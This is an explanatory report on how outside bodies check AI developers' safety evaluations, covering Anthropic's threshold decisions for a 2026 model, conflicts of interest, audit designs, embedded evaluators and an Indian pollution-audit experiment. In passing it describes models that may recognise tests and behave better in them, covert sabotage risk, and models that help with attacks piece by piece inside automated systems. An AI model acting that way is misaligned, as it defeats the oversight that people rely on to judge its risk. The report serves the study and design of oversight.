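# Independent oversight boards for AI developers' safety evaluations: design, record and power to hold companies to account

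## What AI developers test themselves, and why outsiders check it

An independent oversight board for AI safety evaluations is a group outside an AI company's management that checks how the company tests its models for danger and what it concludes from the tests. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or would do something harmful, for example whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or would tamper with the systems of the company that runs it. Developers, the companies that build the most capable models, run most of these tests themselves and largely decide for themselves whether the results allow them to keep training a model, use it internally or release it. A developer's judgement of how dangerous its own model is, based on its own tests, is called a self-assessment.

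Several developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards different test results require. Its central parts are thresholds, the levels of ability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards, such as limits on who can use the model or stronger protection against theft. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also has one.

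### One model, from training to release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and it published enough about the testing for an outsider to follow most of the path. (It sells the same model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1, with tighter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.) The rules in force were those of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a framework the company describes as voluntary. It has four thresholds:

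- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic calls this CB-1.
- The model can stand in for the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop a new weapon of this kind. This is CB-2.
- People rely on the model heavily, it has wide access to sensitive systems, and it is capable enough of acting covertly that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe.
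- The model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that the company evaluates several snapshots taken during training, then makes its final determination on the version it plans to release. For some tests it used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the usual safeguards. A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses gets a low score whatever it is able to do, so a tester who wants to know the worst case has to get past the refusals. Developers use prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation.

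For known biological weapons, Anthropic ran automated tests and compared each score with a level that it treats as notable.

| Test | What the model has to do | Level Anthropic treats as notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | The same, for a second case | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
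| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer virology questions that include images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA synthesis screening evasion | Design DNA fragments that assemble into viruses and get past the checks of firms that make DNA to order | All 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All 5 criteria for 1 pathogen |

Anthropic concluded from these and other results that the model may have CB-1 abilities, but that nobody could say with full confidence that it did. It therefore treated the threshold as crossed and applied the CB-1 safeguards, including filters that screen conversations in real time and security against theft of the model.

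CB-2 was harder to assess, and the evidence came mostly from exercises with human experts. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4. In a separate exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to find a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, while the biologists on the other three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

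That last result could suggest that the model was already substituting for scarce expertise. Anthropic accepted that generalists had largely closed the gap in this scenario, but it gave more weight to the model's weaknesses: few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It decided that the model fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", but still kept the wider biology safeguards it had used for the previous model. The decision seems reasonable, but it rests on judgement because no score in the card settles the question.

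Anthropic itself decided whether to launch the model. Outside evaluators also tested versions of it, and Anthropic states that their input "contributes" to its risk determinations and launch decisions. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer within the company as part of implementing the policy. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and elect some of its directors, has also helped oversee the process. According to the log of policy changes in Anthropic (2026), the trust receives regular briefings, approves the choice of outside reviewers and can ask for an outside review of a risk report.

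Two kinds of document then reach the public. A system card comes out with each model and reports its test results and safeguards. A risk report comes out on its own schedule, covers all the company's models at once, and makes an argument about how much risk they pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds that argument from numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also lists the ways the argument could fail. For instance, the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

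### Where the developer has a choice

Very little of this process follows fixed rules. Anthropic writes in its framework that it cannot yet say in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so it picks the tests as it goes. It plans to drop the DNA screening test from future system cards because a good score may have little to do with whether the designs would work in a laboratory. Dropping the test is sensible if that is so, but the company itself decides whether to retire a test of its own models' dangerous abilities.

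The effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's abilities matters as much as their choice of test. If they try too little, a dangerous model can score as low as a safe one. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of having seriously underestimated a model's abilities to be low.

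Scoring also leaves room for judgment. When Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, the ranking of two older models reversed. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. The change did not affect the conclusion, because both models were far above the experts' average. When a score is close to the threshold, as in the first virology task, a shift of that size would decide which side the model falls on.

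A developer can also change the threshold it tests against. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold, saying the change would track the threat better. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people in question and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to the same article, Anthropic reported in August that its models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold. One argument for the change is that almost any capable research tool significantly helps somebody. But the company rewrote the threshold while its models were approaching it, and they might have met the old one.

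Test results also have to be interpreted. In a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models and because its targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but they would be equally fair if the model had scored low. An outside reviewer would want to know whether the company raises them as readily when scores are low.

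Critics have made the same point about the model's successor, Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the threshold decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered CB-2. He thought most of the decisions were good, including the one on CB-2, but made an exception for Anthropic's decision, again, that the model had not reached the threshold for automated research. Days earlier METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' output, so the estimate does not prove the company wrong. But it is close enough to the threshold that the answer depends on which measure is used.

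Timing is the last of these choices, and perhaps the one outsiders notice least. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better elicitation, and then lengthened the interval to six months. When the checking happens relative to use matters more. A company can use a model long before customers can. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, more capable than Mythos 5, that its staff were already using heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A review tied to the release date would come after months of such use. It would also have to be quick, because new versions can follow each other closely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, ten weeks after the system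 card for version 5.1.

### The conflict of interest

AI companies design, run and mark the safety tests of models they stand to gain from releasing. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a 2024 keynote on this point by Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

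A release decision rests on dozens of judgements like the ones described here, each with a respectable reason behind it. If people who want the model to ship make all of them, the errors are likely to favour release, even if those people are honest. Anthropic does publish much that reflects badly on it. Most of the lapses above are known only because the company reported them, and in its risk report of August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. But most of the evidence stays inside the company, so someone reading the published results cannot tell whether a judgement was sound or merely convenient.

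Competitive pressure from a rival's progress can also affect how much risk a developer accepts. Anthropic explains in its framework that it no longer promises to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what rivals do, because a careful company that paused alone might leave the field to careless ones.

The developers concede much of the case for outside checks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for bringing in outside assessors. Anthropic goes further, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether the case is good enough. Third parties do not currently make these decisions. GovAI welcomed Anthropic's risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they "still largely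 rely on self-reporting".

Developers have the machines and the skills to test their own models, which is a serious argument for leaving the testing with them. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harm, it did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to review the method. OpenAI explained that few organisations outside the large AI companies could have repeated the work. It changed the procedure in response to the reviewers' comments. An outside check therefore does not always mean running the tests again, but whoever does it must be able to look at the evidence and have no stake in the answer.

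### Who checks, and what accountability requires

Review bodies come in four main kinds. A panel is a group of outside experts that a company convenes to advise it or judge its work, such as OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. A board committee is a group of the company's directors who supervise its management. An evaluation organisation is a specialist group that tests models or examines developers' arguments about them. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A public agency is part of a government, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both work with OpenAI.

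Whether any of them holds a company to account depends on what one means by the phrase. In 2007 the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. Accountability, for Bovens, is a relationship between an actor and a forum, and it has three conditions:

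1. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement.
3. The actor may face consequences.

The rest of this report uses the same three conditions to assess every review body, with the AI company as the actor and the review body as the forum.

Under Bovens's definition, the obligation can be self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Consequences can include fines, a veto over the decision or bad publicity. The forum need not impose them itself; an ombudsman, for example, often can only make recommendations and relies on a parliament to apply pressure. Scholars disagree about whether the third condition belongs in the definition, as some think explaining and debating are enough. Bovens includes it because the possibility of consequences, even if they are never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely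 handing over information.

Openness alone does not pass this test, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to examine it. Anthropic publishes its system cards for anyone to read, but those readers have no authority to reject one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer because it can require an outside review of a risk report, but The Next Web reported that the trust had not done so as of August 2026.

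## Deciding what the body reviews and what form it takes

Anyone setting up a review body has to decide first what to ask it. "Check the company's safety evaluations" could mean at least five different jobs:

- judging whether the company designed and ran its tests properly
- judging whether the results support its conclusion
- running new tests to see whether they agree
- checking whether the company did what its safety framework requires
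- judging whether its practices as a whole are safe

These jobs call for different people and different evidence, and a company can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose, for example, that a developer reports that its new model is below the cyber threshold in its safety framework, which it defines as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without expert help. Its evidence is the model's results on 50 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model solved 31, fewer than the 35 that the company had decided beforehand to treat as a warning sign.

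### Checking the tests and the conclusion

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts outside assessments into three kinds. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine the developer's own tests and reasoning. In a robustness assessment, they investigate the same safety claim by different methods. In supplementation, they lend the developer expertise or staff that it lacks. The Forum is an industry body whose members are AI developers, and its report describes what those companies do or have considered doing but does not set standards.

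The most direct way to confirm a result is to run the test again with the same prompts and scoring. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, so 31 out of 50 would be a natural candidate. They might find that a fault in the scoring program had marked five correct solutions as wrong, making the real score 36. But repeating the test would not show whether the exercises were the right ones to set. It also requires nearly the same version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. Because a model's answers vary between runs, a difference of a point or two would mean little.

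In a methodology review, assessors study the design of the tests without running them. They mainly examine construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. The Forum gives the example of capture-the-flag exercises, which may test real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. In the invented case, reviewers might object that every exercise has a known solution and no defender is watching, so the score is weak evidence about attacks on well-defended systems. They might also ask where the figure of 35 came from. They would miss the scoring fault, which shows up only when somebody runs the tests. The Forum advises holding these reviews early, while the company can still change the design.

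Reviewers can also examine the argument that leads from the results to the decision, which the Forum calls a holistic review. They look for gaps in reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence for an ability as evidence that it is absent, or underestimating attackers' competence. The developer in the example concludes from 19 failed exercises that its model cannot break into a real company. Reviewers could reject that inference without disputing any of the scores. But they work from documents, which describe how the company intends its tests and safeguards to work and may not match what happens in practice.

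Robustness assessors choose their own methods. They might build a realistic company network, give the model better tools than the developer did, and let it work for several days. If the model breaks in, the developer's claim is false, whatever the exercises showed. If it fails, the claim gains only limited support, because a more skilled team might have got more out of the model. The Forum also includes adversarial testing in this category, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards as an attacker would. This has little bearing on whether a model has crossed an ability threshold, but it becomes important once a company accepts that its model has done so and relies on the safeguards to prevent harm.

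Supplementation does not check the company's judgement. Professional penetration testers might help the developer write harder exercises, which would improve the evidence, but no outsider would have assessed the developer's conclusion. In Bovens's terms, these experts work for the actor and are not part of the forum. When a system card mentions outside experts, it is worth finding out which of these things they did.

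The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, and that a model close to one might also benefit from robustness testing. This seems a sensible way to use scarce effort, but it relies on the company's own tests to estimate how far the model is from a threshold. If those tests underestimate the model's abilities, the company will order too little review.

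### Checking whether the company kept its own rules

A developer can run good tests, draw a fair conclusion and still break its own safety framework, for example by testing months late. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) proposed that an independent party assess whether a company is following its framework. When they wrote, 12 companies had published frameworks, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

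Loosely worded commitments are hard for reviewers to check. Reviewers can grade each commitment as written, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. Alternatively, the company can restate each commitment as an objective and attach controls to it, meaning specific measures that are either in place or not. For the objective that a company's safety argument should stay accurate after release, Homewood and colleagues' sample controls include two named staff members who monitor it and a quarterly review of the threats. Reviewers then test a random selection of controls. They could also rate each process on a five-point maturity scale, but Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes further than a compliance review needs to.

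The work involved in a compliance review can vary widely. In the most modest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads organisation charts, board minutes and public documents, and grades the framework as written. In the most thorough, the firm brings in technical specialists, who interview staff and test the company's systems. Reviewers who see only charts and minutes will have trouble telling whether practice has drifted from policy, which is presumably what readers of the review want to know.

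For the cyber claim, the controls might require the company to test the version it releases, finish before the launch decision and have a named officer sign the result. Reviewers could confirm all of that without learning whether the model can break into a bank. Homewood and colleagues account for this limit by separating compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, in which reviewers ask whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to contain the risk. If Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing its policy when it rewrote its CB-2 threshold, a compliance reviewer would have had nothing to object to. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether the new threshold is too lenient.

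Some commitments are also worded so that a company cannot break them. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. Anthropic would comply with this whether or not it consulted anyone. They recommend replacing such wording with conditions that trigger a duty to act. A first compliance review might be worth doing just to list the promises that nobody can check.

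Despite these limits, compliance reviews have advantages. Accountants and other auditors have long experience with them, reviewers do not have to settle scientific disputes about what a test measures, and a company will find it hard to explain away a plain breach of its own policy. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other settings in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and sometimes told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. They also cite reasons for employees to keep quiet, including fear of retaliation and pay that depends on the company's success. Nobody knows yet which effect is stronger in AI companies.

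They favour a review every 12 months for companies that want to do more than the minimum. Reviews tied to releases would come when the risk is highest, but companies are likely to resist them because they could delay a launch. Companies may not keep full control of the timing. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models.

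### Auditing the whole company, and how sure an auditor can be

The broadest question is whether a company's practices are safe overall. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how auditors might answer it by using confidential information to verify a developer's safety claims and to judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote such audits.

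Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the risk. They describe four ways this happens, and all of them could affect the cyber claim:

- The model that the auditors tested is below the threshold, but the company has a more capable one that only its staff use.
- After the audit, the company connects the model to a new tool or loosens a filter.
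- The model refuses to carry out an attack when a user asks for one in a chat, but helps with it piece by piece as part of a larger automated system.
- The company protects its public service well and its internal systems badly, so a thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards.

Auditors also have to tell readers how much confidence a finding deserves. For this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditors have to take on trust from the company. The costs below are estimates that the proposal describes as highly uncertain.

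| Level | What it demands | What a reader can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of several versions of the model through an interface, plus some confidential documents; $300,000 to $600,000 | The auditors found no glaring problems in the system they examined, assuming that the company's statements are true | Abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out; practice that differs from the documents; anything the company hides |
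| 2, moderate | Several months at least; deeper access to the main systems, internal records and staff in several departments; $1 million or more | The auditors' own evidence supports the claims in the areas they sampled, and the model they tested is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision; several million dollars a year | The conclusion is very likely to be true, and the auditors would have noticed most attempts at concealment | Deception good enough to defeat the monitoring itself |
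| 4, very high | Continuous checks that extend to the computer hardware, several independent teams and unannounced inspections; several million dollars a year | The claim holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for each level. At level 1, the imaginary auditors test a system through an interface for three weeks and write that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That statement is much weaker than a developer's claim to be below the threshold, because it would be just as true of a model that could do the damage with better tools or another month of effort. But a developer could quote it next to that claim, and many readers would take the two as equivalent.

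At level 2, auditors would rerun a sample of the 50 exercises and check that the company followed its release procedure. They would have a good chance of catching a developer that had reported only its most convenient results. They would probably not discover a stronger model that the company had trained but not disclosed, because they would need the records of computing use that auditors see at level 3.

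Levels 1 and 2 therefore suit a reader who thinks the company is honest but may have made mistakes, and offer little to one who suspects it is hiding something. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Practice so far is at level 1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level, though they concede that some other fields would not call such work an audit. Fortune (2026) likewise compared level 1 to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

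An assurance level describes how thoroughly auditors checked a company, not whether they found it safe. Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a company that advertises a level 2 audit without publishing the conclusion has not told its customers whether its safeguards are good.

### Panel, committee, evaluator or embedded team

Several kinds of body can review the same question. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier divided the design of a board into five choices: what it is responsible for, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and what resources it has. They concluded that no single design suits every company. The same choices apply to bodies that review safety evaluations.

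**A standing panel** can combine technical, legal and ethical expertise, and well-known members make it harder for a company to ignore. Members can also remember what the company told them last year. Schuett and colleagues note that if the panel is a separate legal entity, the company can bind itself by contract to follow the panel's decisions, and one panel can serve several companies. Its weakness is that it may spend too little time on the work. None of the external boards they looked at seemed to require full-time work. The ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, met officially twice a year, and an advisory council at Google planned four meetings a year. New versions of a model sometimes come only ten weeks apart, so a panel that met every three months could miss one entirely.

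A panel's effectiveness depends partly on its rules of procedure. A panel that can meet only at the company's request will be slow in an emergency, and one that needs a very large majority may never decide anything. External panels also depend heavily on what the company chooses to show them. In the cyber example, a panel would be well placed to challenge the figure of 35 or the wording of the threshold, but would struggle to find the fault in the scoring program.

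**A committee of directors** has the most direct authority. The directors set the company's priorities and can replace its senior executives, so they can act on a finding the same day. But as Schuett and colleagues point out, many directors work part-time and rely on management for their information, and few could assess a capture-the-flag exercise unaided. They also share responsibility for the company's commercial success, which gives outsiders less reason to accept their verdict. The committee seems more useful for commissioning a review and receiving the results. A group of employees would get information more easily than a panel or the directors, but management could disband it at any time.

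**A contracted evaluator** usually has the best technical skills and can start testing as soon as a model is ready. Homewood and colleagues rate specialist evaluation firms highly for AI expertise and poorly for experience of compliance work, and the big accounting firms the opposite way. They suggest combining the two. The drawback is a lack of continuity, because the evaluator typically sees one model for a few weeks and then leaves.

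Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses what happens during earlier internal use, and also leaves out the procedures and controls around the model, on which much of the risk depends. Apollo is an evaluation organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers. It has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it is arguing for work it hopes to do, but the argument is still good. In the cyber example, a contracted evaluator might confirm that the released model is below the threshold and never learn that staff had been running a stronger one since the spring.

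**An embedded team** works inside the company and is meant to close that gap. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It prioritizes three subjects: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. It also calls for evaluators to have as much access as company staff who do similar work. Evaluators who stay can check whether the company fixed the problems they reported, which those on short contracts can rarely do.

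Evaluators who spend a year alongside a company's staff may start to share their assumptions. One remedy is to have more than one team. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to embed several organisations with different specialities, and to let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's employees. That would help, but qualified evaluators are scarce and each company would need more of them.

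An embedded team may also see a great deal without answering any specific question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around the developer's specific safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or disprove. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

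None of these forms gives reviewers a public mandate if the company sets them up. A government agency would have one, but Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because governments have trouble hiring enough specialists and keeping pace with the technology. In their model, legitimacy would come from public rules about who may audit and penalties for auditing badly.

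A company that can afford it would do best to combine several forms. For the cyber claim, a contracted evaluator could rerun the exercises and try harder ones, an embedded team could watch the versions that only staff use, and a panel could judge whether the threshold itself was sensible. The directors would need to receive all their reports. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company's own teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch their mistakes. The terms of reference should therefore state which checks each body will make and which remain the company's job.

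## Choosing, paying and protecting the reviewers

A review body can have a sensible remit and still go easy on the company it reviews. The company can influence its reviewers in four ways:

- by choosing people it expects to be lenient
- by paying them
- through other ties, such as shares, consulting work or a job offer
- by punishing them for a bad finding, or leaving them afraid that it might

Removing one conflict of interest may leave others in place. Reviewers who take no money may still hope the company will invite them back, and reviewers with a guaranteed fee may hope it will hire them.

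Letting a company choose its own reviewer can bias the published reviews even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose three evaluation organisations all report exactly what they believe, but one tends to give developers the benefit of the doubt when a score is close to a threshold. A company that can choose freely has a reason to hire that one every time, and the published reviews would then be too favourable. The other two organisations would also notice who was getting the work, which would give them a reason to become more lenient.

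### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on choosing and paying reviewers comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who reported the plant's emissions to the state regulator. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some plants but not others (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

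The sample had 473 plants, and the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system. It differed from the old one in four respects:

1. Each plant got an auditor at random and had no say in the choice.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
3. Independent engineers went back and repeated about a fifth of the auditors' readings, which they picked at random.
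4. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

The researchers also took measurements at plants under the old system and found that many audits there were false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the plant had neither chosen nor paid them. This suggests that changing who chose and paid the auditors helped more than replacing bad auditors with good ones would have.

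The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations under the new system, relative to the old one. The average change was modest, and most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator received accurate readings.

It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to AI. The four changes were introduced together, so the results do not show what random assignment would achieve without the re-checks, or what central payment would achieve without either. Random assignment also needs a reasonably large pool. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors for one to stand in for another. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and the few organisations able to assess them have different specialities. If a review needs people who can study a model's internal workings, there may be only two candidates, one of whom already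 does business with the company, and drawing lots between them would not achieve much.

Re-checks would also be harder. An engineer can measure the same chimney again to check whether the auditor's reading was right. Some parts of a safety evaluation can be checked this way, since a second team can rescore the same transcripts. But when reviewers judge whether a model can substitute for scarce weapons experts, no later measurement is likely to settle who was right, so paying them for accuracy would be very difficult.

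The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Most AI reviewers report to the company, the public or both. Accurate findings may change a company's behaviour less when they don't go to an authority with that kind of power.

AI evaluators are probably more trustworthy to begin with than the Gujarat auditors were. Many are research organisations whose reputation depends on their work, and there is no sign that they invent results. The 80% figure is therefore not a reliable forecast of what the same reform would do for AI.

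### Who chooses and who pays at AI companies

AI companies still choose their own reviewers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by "company-selected vendors", an arrangement no one would accept for cars or medicines. OpenAI picked the four organisations it signed up in November 2026, including Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each person the lab sends in, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

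Those grounds are fair for a company about to show outsiders its confidential work, but the company could also use them to keep out a critic. Transluce has promised to report which of its access requests OpenAI turns down. Evaluators could also publish how many of their staff the company rejected and on what grounds.

As for payment, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, set out what it considers acceptable in its open letter of September 18, 2026. The letter has five conditions:

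- Evaluators should be independent and keep editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that survives such conclusions.
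- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff.

The AI Evaluator Forum does not rule out a company paying its evaluator. Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, so they were partly setting terms for their own work, but academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed.

On the day the letter came out, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from the inside (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). This arrangement does not seem to meet the condition on other business. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

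Accenture was already a major business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies had set up a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues sell to clients. Because of this sort of conflict, American law has since 2002 barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

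Accenture does have the advantage of size. It can hire enough people to ease the shortage of evaluators, and it can afford to lose one client's evaluation fees far more easily than a small nonprofit can. Outsiders may therefore worry less about those fees than about the rest of its relationship with the client.

According to Stanciuc, Anthropic said that reviewers should be paid from pooled or government sources, and that it would pay Accenture itself because neither source exists yet. That is candid, and outsiders can hold Anthropic to it if a pooled fund appears. But the lack of a fund does not explain why Anthropic chose a firm with so much other business at stake.

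Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for their six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and desks. METR also relies on donations and says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Its largest grant as of 2025 came through the Audacious Project, which raises money from wealthy donors for charitable projects.

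Refusing payment from developers removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it makes an evaluator's budget depend on donors, who can lose interest and may have a financial stake in AI themselves.

### Ties between evaluators, donors and laboratories

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve member organisations. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a danger.

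Bak-Coleman's examples include the head of Guidelight, a member organisation, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before running a charitable funder's AI programme. Another is a METR board member who was formerly its chief operating officer and a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and their investors' charities paid for the environmental inspectors.

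Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down the details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks the whole network might fail that test, regardless of any individual's intentions.

The argument is more convincing about how these ties look than about which way they would bias a report. An investor in Anthropic would gain from a reassuring report, but many of these donors give money because they fear AI and might prefer an alarming one. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", could reasonably worry about both. Whatever the donors want, if most evaluators share funders, former colleagues and a view of which risks matter, they are likely to overlook the same things. Embedding four of them would then provide less of a cross-check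 than embedding four unconnected evaluators.

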